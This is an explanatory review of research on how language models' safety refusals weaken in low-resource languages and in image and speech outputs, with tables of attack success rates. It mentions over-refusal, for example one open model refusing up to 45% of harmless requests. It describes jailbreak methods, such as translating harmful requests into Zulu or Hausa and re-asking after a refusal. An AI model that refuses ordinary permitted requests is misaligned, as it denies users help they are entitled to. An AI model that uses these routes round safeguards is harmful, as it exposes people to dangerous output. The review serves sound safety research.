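# The safety gap between languages as a precedent for safety gaps between text, image and speech outputs

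## Safety training, low-resource languages and models that produce several media

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with examples in English. The models refuse less reliably when the same request comes in a language with little training data. Researchers showed this in 2023 by translating harmful English requests into such languages and sending them to OpenAI's GPT-4. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) counts this result among the early evidence.

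Many newer models produce pictures as well as text, and some produce speech. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *UniSAFE* that image outputs were less safe than text outputs. This gap resembles the one between languages. If the two gaps have the same causes, remedies developed for languages might also work for pictures and speech. Otherwise, the resemblance could mislead people about what causes the newer gap.

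### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Pretraining does not mark some text as better to produce than other text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a pretrained model has learned a fair amount of dangerous knowledge, and pretraining does nothing to stop the model from sharing it.

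Safety training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with the replies they want and train the model to predict those replies token by token. For a harmful request, the reply is a refusal, sometimes with a safer suggestion.

Preference training comes next, and it uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better and one worse. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, developers fit a second model that predicts their verdicts, and the language model then learns by trial and error to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the second model and trains on the pairs directly. For one pair, the quantity that training tries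 to make small is

loss = −log σ( β · [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] ), where r(reply) = log( p(reply) / p₀(reply) )

Here p is the probability the model currently gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

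In a DPO pair for a harmful request, the chosen reply might be a refusal and the rejected reply the harmful answer. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both r values are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then makes the refusal twice as likely and the harmful answer half as likely, with β set to 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. The weight updates also shrink, because DPO scales each one by how badly the model still ranks the pair, and that factor falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this factor can cause the model to degenerate.

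Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, fine-tune a model on refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instructions, then apply DPO to pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model. The harmless requests are meant to prevent over-refusal, in which a model that sees too many refusals starts refusing innocent questions. Many of them copy the wording of a harmful request and replace only the dangerous element, so the model cannot tell the two apart by phrasing alone.

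The DPO formula contains requests and replies but no separate term for harm, so the model has to learn about harm from those examples. If every refusal in the data is an English text reply to an English text request, it is an open question whether the model will also refuse harmful requests in Zulu or requests for harmful images.

### Why the examples are mostly English text

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on language model safety published by December 2024. Of these, 113 were only in English and 10 only in Chinese. Most were for testing models, and only 6 consisted of good example conversations made specifically for training. The review deliberately excluded image and audio datasets, so it has no comparable count for other media.

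Public datasets are an imperfect guide to what companies do, because companies also train on private data, but companies' own reports also describe little multilingual safety work. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Of the 24 models with a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful output) in several languages. Some developers may do this work without reporting it. Yong and colleagues also reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that English was studied almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. About half of the English-only safety papers do not name the language they studied.

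Neuwinger and colleagues list four obstacles to improving safety in low-resource languages. Native speakers who will write and rate harmful material are expensive and take time to recruit. Human red-teaming gives the best data but is rarely done at scale in smaller languages. Machine-translated English examples miss local dangers, such as a regional extremist group or a slur with no English counterpart. Finally, language models often refuse when developers ask them to translate or invent harmful requests, because they have already had safety training.

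A low-resource language is one with little text and few tools available for training models. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), the usual reference, sorts the world's languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much unlabelled text and labelled data they have. It measures unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated for some task, by counting datasets in two large catalogues. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, including Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia. Class 5 contains seven, including English. A language with many speakers can still be in a low class. Amharic, with about 22 million speakers, is in class 2.

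It helps to keep the two measures apart because pretraining uses unlabelled text, while safety training needs something much closer to labelled data. Indonesian is in class 3, whose languages have a strong web presence but not enough labelled data. A model could plausibly understand Indonesian quite well and still have seen hardly any Indonesian refusals. In a class 0 language it would lack both the understanding and the refusals, so its failures there might have a different explanation. The classes are an imperfect guide, because Joshi and colleagues made their counts before the current generation of chatbots and did not count safety data. Later researchers also use "low-resource" loosely. MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, has Bengali in its low-resource tier, whereas Joshi and colleagues put it in class 3.

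### How one model produces text, images and speech

A unified model both understands and generates more than one medium, for example text and images. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, require it to perform at least one understanding task, such as answering a question about a photo, and at least one generation task, such as drawing a picture. GPT-5 and Gemini are commercial examples, and BAGEL and the Janus series are open ones.

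Developers usually build a unified model by changing the architecture of an existing language model and training it further on images. The choice of starting model matters for safety. According to Peng and colleagues, Janus-Pro started from a base model, which has only been pretrained, while BAGEL started from a model that had already gone through instruction training. A unified model's failure to refuse may therefore predate its training on images.

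There are two main ways for such a model to produce an image. In the first, it generates the image much as it generates a sentence. A separate image tokenizer has learned a fixed vocabulary of numbered visual fragments. If each fragment covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 384 by 384 pixels becomes a sequence of 576 numbers, called image tokens. The language model predicts these tokens one after another, and a decoder converts the finished sequence into pixels. Chameleon and Emu3 represent images as discrete tokens of this kind.

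The alternative is to generate the image with a diffusion component, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The language model processes the request, and its internal output guides each step. Show-o2 combines token-by-token prediction with diffusion in roughly this way, and JanusFlow uses a close relative of diffusion called rectified flow. Lee and colleagues also describe models that refine text and image tokens together, in any order, over several passes, so the boundary between the two approaches is not sharp.

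Speech output follows the same pattern. An audio tokenizer can split a recording into short slices and assign each a number, or token, from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then predicts speech tokens, and a decoder turns them into sound. Alternatively, the language model can guide a separate diffusion or flow component that generates the audio. A system can also write an ordinary text answer and have a text-to-speech program read it aloud, an option that images lack. The decision to refuse then happens entirely in text, so any gap between spoken and written answers should be small. Unlike a picture, speech is also still language however the system produces it. The UniSAFE tests cover only text and images, and Peng and colleagues study only vision-language models.

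### Measuring a gap

Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful output, so a lower rate is safer. Because there are thousands of outputs to judge, another AI model nearly always decides which are harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues use a single judge model for their main results, while Lee and colleagues average the verdicts of three. Images make judging harder because an output that is harmless alone can be harmful in context. For example, an instruction to open a panel and disconnect a wire is harmful if the user's photo shows high-voltage equipment. Peng and colleagues therefore have their judge assess each output twice, once alone and once with a summary of what the user wanted.

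A model can have a low attack success rate without recognising harmful requests. It may have misunderstood a Zulu prompt, or produced an image too garbled to do harm. Safety that results from such failures tends to disappear as models improve. To distinguish it from real refusals, Peng and colleagues record explicit refusals separately from other harmless replies.

A request can change in language, input medium or output medium while its meaning stays the same. For example, someone who wants to know how to mend a bicycle tyre can ask in Swahili, ask in English by speaking or by sending a photo of the written question, or type the question in English and ask for a drawing as the answer.

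| What changes | What stays fixed | Name of the difference in safety |
|---|---|---|
| The language | Text in, text out | Language gap |
| The medium of the request | The language; the answer is text | Input gap |
| The medium of the answer | The language; the request is comparable | Output gap |

The size of each gap is a subtraction:

gap = attack success rate in the tested condition − attack success rate in English text

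"English text" here means a typed English request with a text answer. A hypothetical model that gives harmful output for 5% of requests in English text and 30% in Swahili has a language gap of 25 percentage points. A positive gap means that the tested condition is less safe than English text. Both rates are needed to interpret the gap, because a model that complies with every harmful request has no gap, and making the English answers less safe narrows the gap without protecting anyone.

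Some tests mix input and output gaps. Of the seven tasks in UniSAFE, answering a text request with an image changes only the output compared with a text-only exchange, and answering an image with text changes only the input. Image editing takes a picture and an instruction and returns a picture, so its safety gap with English text is partly an input gap and partly an output gap.

A second difficulty with the output gap is finding comparable requests. Some harms make sense only as text and others mostly as pictures. Lee and colleagues wrote 781 descriptions of harmful targets for image outputs and 1,226 for text outputs, then posed each image target in four ways and each text target in three. The target is therefore constant across the image tasks, but the image and text targets differ, so part of any difference between image and text results could come from the targets themselves.

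### What the comparison has to establish

Two explanations of the language gap may also explain the output gap. The first is that safety data is sparse. The model was trained on few refusals in Swahili, and perhaps on few or none in reply to requests for pictures. The second is that safety training may transfer poorly between requests with different internal representations, the lists of numbers into which the model's layers convert a request. Training on English refusals also changes the model's behaviour in Swahili if the English and Swahili versions of a request have similar representations, but it may not if the representations are far apart. Lemofouet and colleagues list both a shortage of native-language preference data and poor transfer of safety representations among the causes of failure in low-resource languages, along with uneven pretraining and a lack of evaluations that take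 culture into account.

These explanations depend on each other. If languages fully shared representations, English examples would be enough for all of them, and the shortage of examples in other languages would hardly matter. Separate representations would also hardly matter if every language had plenty of examples. Telling the causes apart therefore requires interventions, such as adding examples in one condition and checking whether another improves.

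A typed English request for a harmful picture may use nearly the same words as a request for text that the model already refuses. Recognising the harm should not be difficult, so if the model complies, the failure probably occurs somewhere between recognising the request and producing the image. The language gap is more like a gap between input media than one between output media, because a familiar meaning arrives in an unfamiliar form. Most of the evidence on media concerns inputs and is not evidence about outputs.

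To narrow the safety gap between languages, researchers have added safety examples in more languages, translated requests into English before answering, and altered internal representations directly. Each method has a fairly obvious counterpart for images. Developers could add refusals of image requests to the training data, have the model describe the planned picture in writing so that a text safety check can read it first, or adjust the model's internal representations in a similar way. It is not yet known whether any of these methods lowers the attack success rate for images and speech as it does for languages, or how many harmless image requests the model would refuse as a result.

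## How far safety falls in low-resource languages

### The 2023 tests on GPT-4

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) made one of the first measurements of the language gap in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a published set of 520 harmful instructions in English, into twelve other languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand. They counted a reply as harmful if it engaged with the request, as a refusal if it declined the request as harmful, and as unclear if it was nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

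Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful replies to about 1% of requests in the original English, but to 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The figure people usually quote, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of those four languages. Each of the eight high- and mid-resource languages stayed under 15%, but those are single-language rates, so they aren't directly comparable with 79%. The combined rate for four high-resource languages (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) was 11%. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 79% against 11% for an attacker who tries four languages, and 53% against 1% for someone who asks only in Zulu or only in English.

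If success in one low-resource language were independent of success in another, the rates for the four languages would combine to about 84%, which is close to the actual 79%. A request that failed in Guarani therefore still had a good chance of succeeding in Zulu, and testing a model in one low-resource language is a poor guide to its safety in another.

The test covered one model and relied on machine translation. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's training data, so Yong and colleagues could show that the safeguards failed in these languages but not why. The figures are also three years old, and GPT-4 has had many successors.

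In 2023, Deng, Zhang and colleagues, who built the MultiJail prompts, studied both accidental and deliberate cases of unsafe output. In the accidental case, a person asks a question in their own language and gets an unsafe answer without trying to get round the safeguards. In the deliberate case, the person is trying to defeat them. According to Lemofouet and colleagues' summary, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content. The accidental case is easy to neglect because nobody is attacking the model. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite later work in Hausa, a West African language, in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Someone asking in good faith would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

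### Harmful replies and irrelevant ones

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, ran a similar test on GPT-4 with a different translation system, and separated two effects. In low-resource languages the replies became more harmful, and they also became less relevant: GPT-4 more often repeated the prompt, produced nonsense or answered some other question. Shen and colleagues measure the effects with two rates:

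harmful rate = harmful replies / (harmful replies + harmless replies)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant replies / all replies

A response counted as "harmless" if the model recognised the malicious intent and refused. In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was 0% to 2% and the following rate was at least 98%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate was 25% to 38% and the following rate was 65% to 82%.

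The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, so it is higher than an ordinary attack success rate. In Igbo, for instance, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 38% and a following rate of 72%, so about 27% of all requests yielded something harmful. GPT-4 itself classified the replies after a program had translated them into English, so a bad translation could make a sensible reply look irrelevant. Shen and colleagues attribute both effects to the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining, partly because extra safety training helped those languages much less.

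### Safety by failure

The second effect can hide the first, because a model that misunderstands a request rarely gives an answer that would help someone cause harm. The invented figures below illustrate this with one model's replies to 100 harmful requests in each of two languages.

| Invented example, per 100 requests | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 20 |
| Failed replies | 10 | 60 |
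| Harmful replies | 30 | 20 |
| Raw attack success rate | 30% | 20% |
| Harmful share of replies that did not fail | 30 of 90, or 33% | 20 of 40, or 50% |

The model looks safer in language B by the raw rate of harmful replies. But when it gave a proper reply, it refused two thirds of the time in language A and only half the time in language B. If the developer improved the model's ability in language B without adding safety training, and the 60 requests that used to fail split between refusals and harmful replies as the other 40 did, the raw rate in language B would rise from 20% to 50%.

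The raw rate measures how much harm a user can get out of the model today. The second rate is a better guide to whether the model has learned to refuse, but it can also mislead, because the requests a model manages in a weak language may be the simpler ones, and the model might treat harder ones differently.

In GPT-4 results from 2023, the raw rate of harmful replies was lower in Hmong (29%) than in Scots Gaelic (43%), but two thirds of the Hmong replies were unclear, against 12% of the Scots Gaelic ones. Excluding unclear replies, the harmful share was 86% in Hmong and 49% in Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests.

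The most extreme case is Hausa. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model without any Hausa safety training appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts, which would be a perfect score. But an AI judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality, and manual inspection showed that the model often had not engaged with the prompt at all. The model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless Hausa prompts.

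### Separating comprehension from refusal

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. They wrote 228 of the requests around Nigerian circumstances, such as election rumours and ethnic insults, and adapted the rest from existing test sets. Two native speakers per language separately scored how harmful and helpful the replies were and whether the model had understood the request. The results come from a 30% sample of the replies, or about 120 for each model in each language, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

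They calculate the gap using the subtraction described in the previous section. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and comprehension is the share of replies that showed understanding of the request.

| Model | English attack success rate | Yoruba gap | Yoruba comprehension | Pidgin gap | Pidgin comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | +23 | 72% | +5 | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | +15 | 31% | +15 | 68% |
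| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | −7 | 92% | −1 | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | −12 | 8% | +15 | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | −23 | 8% | +12 | 50% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | −35 | 28% | −12 | 52% |

Aya 101, a model Cohere trained on 101 languages, had the largest drop in attack success rate, from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba (a gap of −0.35), but there is no sign that it was safer in Yoruba. Its comprehension also fell, from 68% to 28%, and it refused none of the Yoruba requests. In both languages, it gave nearly nine harmful replies for every ten that showed understanding, though this ratio is rough because the annotators scored harm and comprehension independently.

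Qwen3 32B understood 8% of the requests in Yoruba and had an attack success rate of 1%. In Pidgin it understood 87%, and its attack success rate was 28%, about twice its rate in English. If Anyanwu and colleagues had tested only Yoruba and measured only harm, Qwen3 would have ranked as the safest of the six models.

GPT-4o Mini has the clearest positive gap in Yoruba, +0.23. It refused 47% of the English requests and 1% of the Yoruba ones, and confusion cannot explain the difference because it understood most of the Yoruba requests. Its comprehension score is lower in English (50%) than in Yoruba, although it obviously understands English. Its short refusals may have given annotators too little evidence that it had understood the requests.

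Gemini 2.0 Flash had gaps near zero in both languages and understood nearly everything. It is the best evidence in this group that a model can be competent in a low-resource language and about as safe there as in English. But Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that the later Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful English prompts and only 35% to 55% of the same prompts in West African languages. Faruna used just 14 prompts and counted refusals, not harmful replies. Fewer refusals do not always mean more harmful replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash also refused less in Yoruba than in English (55% against 69%), yet its harmful replies did not increase.

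Some researchers distrust automatic judges in these languages so much that they avoid attack success rates altogether. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured what happens inside four small open models when they read harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. At a given layer, they average the model's internal representations of harmful English prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. The difference, r(English), is the refusal direction. They compute the same difference for another language and ask how much of the English one it reproduces:

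retained share = [ r(English) · r(other) ] / [ r(English) · r(English) ] × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The share would be 100% if harmful prompts in Swahili shifted the model exactly as harmful prompts in English do. At the layer for which Oppong and colleagues give full figures, it was below 10% for nearly every pairing of model and language, and sometimes negative. For Hausa in Qwen2.5 it was about 1%. The one large exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, and Llama was also comparatively good at refusing in Swahili.

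Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to begin a reply with a standard refusal in either English or the prompt's language. The average was about 1%. This figure is harder to interpret because a model that produces garbled text is also unlikely to produce a standard refusal. Native speakers who read the replies found plenty of garbling, including corrupted Amharic script and stray Bible verses in Twi, but also a coherent, grammatical Swahili reply in which the model Mistral complied with a harmful request. The averages do not separate these two kinds of failure. The researchers say that their evidence is correlational and that larger models may behave differently.

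### Plain requests and adversarial ones

Larger commercial models behave differently, at least when the request is plain. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reports tests of six models in ten languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies in English and the three low-resource languages to 200 plain requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

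| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |

The four open models have large safety gaps between languages, while the two closed ones have almost none. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, judged all the replies, including its own. Native speakers checked samples of its verdicts in nine of the languages, but not in Swahili. The rates appear to be calculated over all 200 requests, since every figure is a multiple of half a percentage point. If so, a failed reply lowers the rate just as a refusal does.

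Atil and colleagues then added two published kinds of adversarial wording, designed to get past safeguards. Averaged over the models, English went from the safest language on plain requests to the least safe under one of the attacks, while Telugu went from among the least safe to the safest under both. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 6% of plain English requests and 50% of plain Telugu ones, but under one attack the rates were 74% in English and 40% in Telugu. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at following complicated instructions, including ones meant to trick them, in languages they know well. If so, Telugu was safer under attack partly because the models did not understand the adversarial wording well enough to follow it.

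The two strongest models showed the opposite of the average result. Under the other attack, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 15% of the English requests and 82% of the Bengali ones. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe replies to none of the English requests and 47.5% of the Swahili ones. The models seem to have understood the attack in both languages but resisted it much better in English. Their results on plain requests, which were similar across languages, therefore understate how much weaker their safety training is in other languages.

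### More recent models

Simply translating a harmful request into a low-resource language now works much less often against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent single harmful requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven models from five companies. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, with 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Swahili. English still had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences in harm between languages were not statistically significant. Language did affect how often replies were irrelevant. The test had only 47 prompts because Marx and Dunaiski kept only those that machine translation handled well. They contrast their Swahili results with the 83% that Deng and colleagues recorded for GPT-3.5 in 2023. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain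 because the models and prompts differ.

English is no longer always the safest language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the MultiJail prompts ten times each through 61 configurations of models from five companies, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, but most of the configurations are the same models at different randomness settings, so the 22 represent fewer separate models. They include all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones, though the DeepSeek configurations had overall attack success rates of only about 3%. The reversal is substantial in Grok, which gave harmful replies to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones.

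Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only looked safer in Bengali because it failed to understand the prompts. An AI judge classified 2.2% of Grok's replies as failures to understand, and correcting for them changed the rates of unsafe replies by less than one percentage point. Grok seems to refuse more reliably in Bengali than in English, where its safety training was weak to begin with. GPT models more often showed the expected drop in safety in low-resource languages, with their highest rates of unsafe replies in Swahili or Javanese.

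Across repeated runs, more prompts in low-resource languages got a refusal on some attempts and a harmful answer on others, so a user who asks again after a refusal is more likely to succeed. Poor translation explains little of the difference between languages in this data. Translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much harder a given prompt becomes in a given language, although a few serious mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases.

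Among studies of open models, Neuwinger and colleagues' covers the most languages. They translated the 200 HarmBench requests into up to 60 languages and made a second test set from 500 other harmful requests in 44 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful replies to none of the original English HarmBench requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the rate fell from 6.5% in English to 4.2% in translation on HarmBench but rose from 0.8% to 3.2% on the second set, so whether a model is safer in English can depend on which requests the test uses. These are raw rates averaged over all the languages, which can easily hide serious failures in a few of them.

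Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B kept attack success rates at or below 0.5% on both sets, in English and in translation. GPT-OSS-20B did so partly by refusing many requests, including 32% of the harmless ones in one set and 45% in the other. Human raters thought some of these requests could be harmful in context, so the true rate of over-refusal is probably lower. Qwen3.5 refused only 3.5% of the harmless HarmBench variants and 17% of the harmless requests in the second set. Its results suggest that a model can have low attack success rates in many languages without refusing most requests, but confirming this would require a test that counts failed replies separately.

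## How far safety differs between text, image and speech outputs

Two benchmarks from 2026, UniSAFE (Lee and colleagues) and Uni-SafeBench (Peng and colleagues), can measure the safety gap between text and image outputs because each sends typed harmful requests to a set of models, asking for text in some cases and a picture in others. For open models, the two benchmarks often give opposite results on which type of output is less safe.

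### UniSAFE

Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft most of the test. For each type of harm, they chose 20 short phrases naming a harmful element, such as a forged university diploma. Gemini placed each element in a plausible setting, described the output a user might want, and wrote requests that would lead to that output in several tasks. Expert reviewers then removed descriptions that did not fit their category and requests that could not plausibly produce the harm.

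Four of the seven tasks produce an image: generating one from a typed request (text-to-image), editing one, combining two, and editing one over four turns. The other three produce text: answering a typed request (text-to-text), answering a request written in an image, and answering a typed question about an image. With 781 targets for each image task and 1,226 for each text task, there are 6,802 requests in total. An appendix counts 862 image targets, but only 781 gives the published total. The output gaps below compare text-to-text with text-to-image because both take only typed text as input.

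Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL 72B judge every output. Each decides whether the output is harmful and rates it 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless output, 2 for moderate risk or 3 for high risk. The attack success rate is the average of the yes-or-no verdicts on harm. The table shows this rate for eight of the twelve systems that did both typed tasks.

| System | Text-to-text | Text-to-image | Output gap (points) |
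|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 26.4% | +20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.4% | 44.0% | +7.6 |
| Show-o | 15.5% | 60.6% | +45.1 |
| Show-o2 | 54.1% | 65.8% | +11.7 |
| BLIP3-o | 47.7% | 61.6% | +13.9 |
| Janus-Pro | 50.3% | 64.1% | +13.8 |
| BAGEL | 54.5% | 66.8% | +12.3 |
| Nexus-GEN | 43.1% | 42.6% | −0.5 |

Eleven of the twelve models produced harmful output more often in images than in text, and for nine of them the gap was between 8 and 17 points. Most of the open models already had a high rate of harmful output in text, so their images were only somewhat worse. GPT-5 was fairly safe in text but more than four times as likely to produce something harmful when asked for a picture, which resembles the pattern in commercial models with a large safety gap between languages.

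Show-o has the largest gap, but its text seems to be safe because the model fails to answer harmful requests, not because it refuses them. When it had to read a request from an image, it gave no harmful answers and had an average rating of exactly 1.00. Refusals score 0, so every reply must have been harmless text rather than a refusal. For typed requests, its average of 1.19 means it refused at most about 12% of the time, so more than 70% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful. Its successor, Show-o2, uses a stronger language model and gave harmful text 54.1% of the time. The gap fell from 45 points to 12, but Show-o2 was less safe than Show-o in both media.

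Lee and colleagues also compared safety with ability across four open models, including Show-o. Attack success in text correlated strongly (0.96) with scores on MMMU, a test of understanding. The correlation between harmful images and image quality was weaker, at 0.53, and could easily be due to chance with only four models.

### How much the judges matter

The three judges' average ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with those of human raters. Lee and colleagues calculated this over 20 averages, one for each task that each of the three systems supports, so it shows that people and judges order the systems and tasks similarly. It doesn't measure how often they agree about a single output, and it would stay high even if people were consistently harsher than the judges.

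Gemini's gap is too small to survive this uncertainty. Human raters gave its text-to-text answers an average risk of 1.69 and its text-to-image outputs 1.42, so they thought that the text was riskier. The individual judges disagree too:

| Judge | Gemini, text | Gemini, image | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.6% | 45.4% | 2.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 52.3% | 48.9% | 12.3% | 28.5% |
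| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 34.3% | 37.7% | 4.2% | 23.4% |

Gemini's gap ranges from −3 to +23 points, depending on the judge. The largest value comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was judging its own text answers, but this may not be favouritism, since it was the most lenient of the three judges on every model's text. The evidence for GPT-5's gap is much stronger. Every judge put it between 16 and 25 points, and the human raters also found its images riskier than its text (0.92 against 0.63).

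### Whether the requests are comparable

The image and text targets that Lee and colleagues wrote cover partly different harms. Six categories, including violence, hate and forgery, appear in both. The image score also includes legal rights, such as copyright and the use of a real person's likeness, while the text score also includes cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm. Because the overall rate weights every category equally, harms scored in only one medium make up a seventh of the weight in the image rate and a third in the text rate. This could matter a good deal, since text results varied more between categories than image results did. Comparing only the six shared categories would be fairer.

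UniSAFE's requests also differ in how explicit they are. Its image requests describe the harmful scene directly, while its text requests are ordinary-sounding tasks whose answers would contain the prohibited material. This probably raises the rate of harmful text outputs. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave harmful output for 48.7% of UniSAFE's text-to-text requests, but for only 1.0% of the text requests in Uni-SafeBench, many of which are much blunter. UniSAFE might have found larger gaps between output types if its text requests had been blunter.

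The text and image results in a single row may also come from different models. Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures, so the 7.6-point difference for Gemini is between two models whose safety training may differ. They tested GPT-5 through a single service for both media, but an outside tester can't tell from that whether the same model writes the text and draws the pictures.

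The open models are easier to interpret because their construction is public. BLIP3-o keeps the weights of Qwen2.5-VL 7B frozen and adds a diffusion component to generate images. Its attack success rate in text, 47.7%, is almost the same as that of Qwen2.5-VL alone, so it keeps the language model's safety, yet its images are 14 points less safe than its text. Damage to the language model is unlikely to explain this gap, but the text and image requests differ too much for the result to prove that safety was lost in generating the images.

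### Refusals from the system and from the model

Lee and colleagues distinguished two kinds of refusal in GPT-5 and Gemini. In a system-level refusal, the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model writes that it won't help. In text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level and most of Gemini's were system-level. In image tasks, all of both models' refusals were system-level. Lee and colleagues suspect that the companies run extra safety filters around image generation.

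The commercial results are limited evidence about safety training because GPT-5's 26.4% is the rate at which harmful pictures got through the model and any filters together. A company could get the same figure by putting a good filter around a model never trained on refused image requests. The filters may also make the gap between text and image safety look smaller than it is. Without them, GPT-5 would lose all of its observed image refusals but keep most of its text refusals, and the rate of harmful images would presumably rise.

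System-level refusals still protect the public, and GPT-5 refused far more often than Gemini in every task. But they are poor evidence of whether what a model learns about safety from text carries over to images, which is the question the comparison with languages raises.

### Uni-SafeBench

Uni-SafeBench has 2,939 malicious requests, of which 630 ask for text, 390 for a new image and 229 for an edit to an existing image. The rest are questions about pictures. Peng and colleagues made the text requests by extending AdvBench, the set that Yong and colleagues translated to test GPT-4. They took the image requests from T2ISafety, an existing dataset for image generators, so the text and image requests differ here too.

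The table shows how often the judge model, Qwen3-VL 8B, rated outputs from four open unified models as harmful, given what the user wanted.

| Model | Harmful text | Refusals in text | Harmful images | Output gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 80.8% | 2.1% | 15.4% | −65.4 |
| JanusFlow | 81.3% | 1.4% | 15.1% | −66.2 |
| Janus-Pro | 34.0% | 39.8% | 19.7% | −14.3 |
| Tar-1.5B | 11.6% | 50.3% | 17.2% | +5.6 |

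The rate of harmful images barely changes from model to model, while the rate of harmful text runs from 12% to 81%. Whether a model produces more harmful text or more harmful images therefore depends almost entirely on its text rate. Emu3 and JanusFlow have large negative gaps, meaning more harmful text than images, because they comply with nearly every text request. Peng and colleagues mark neither model as safety-trained.

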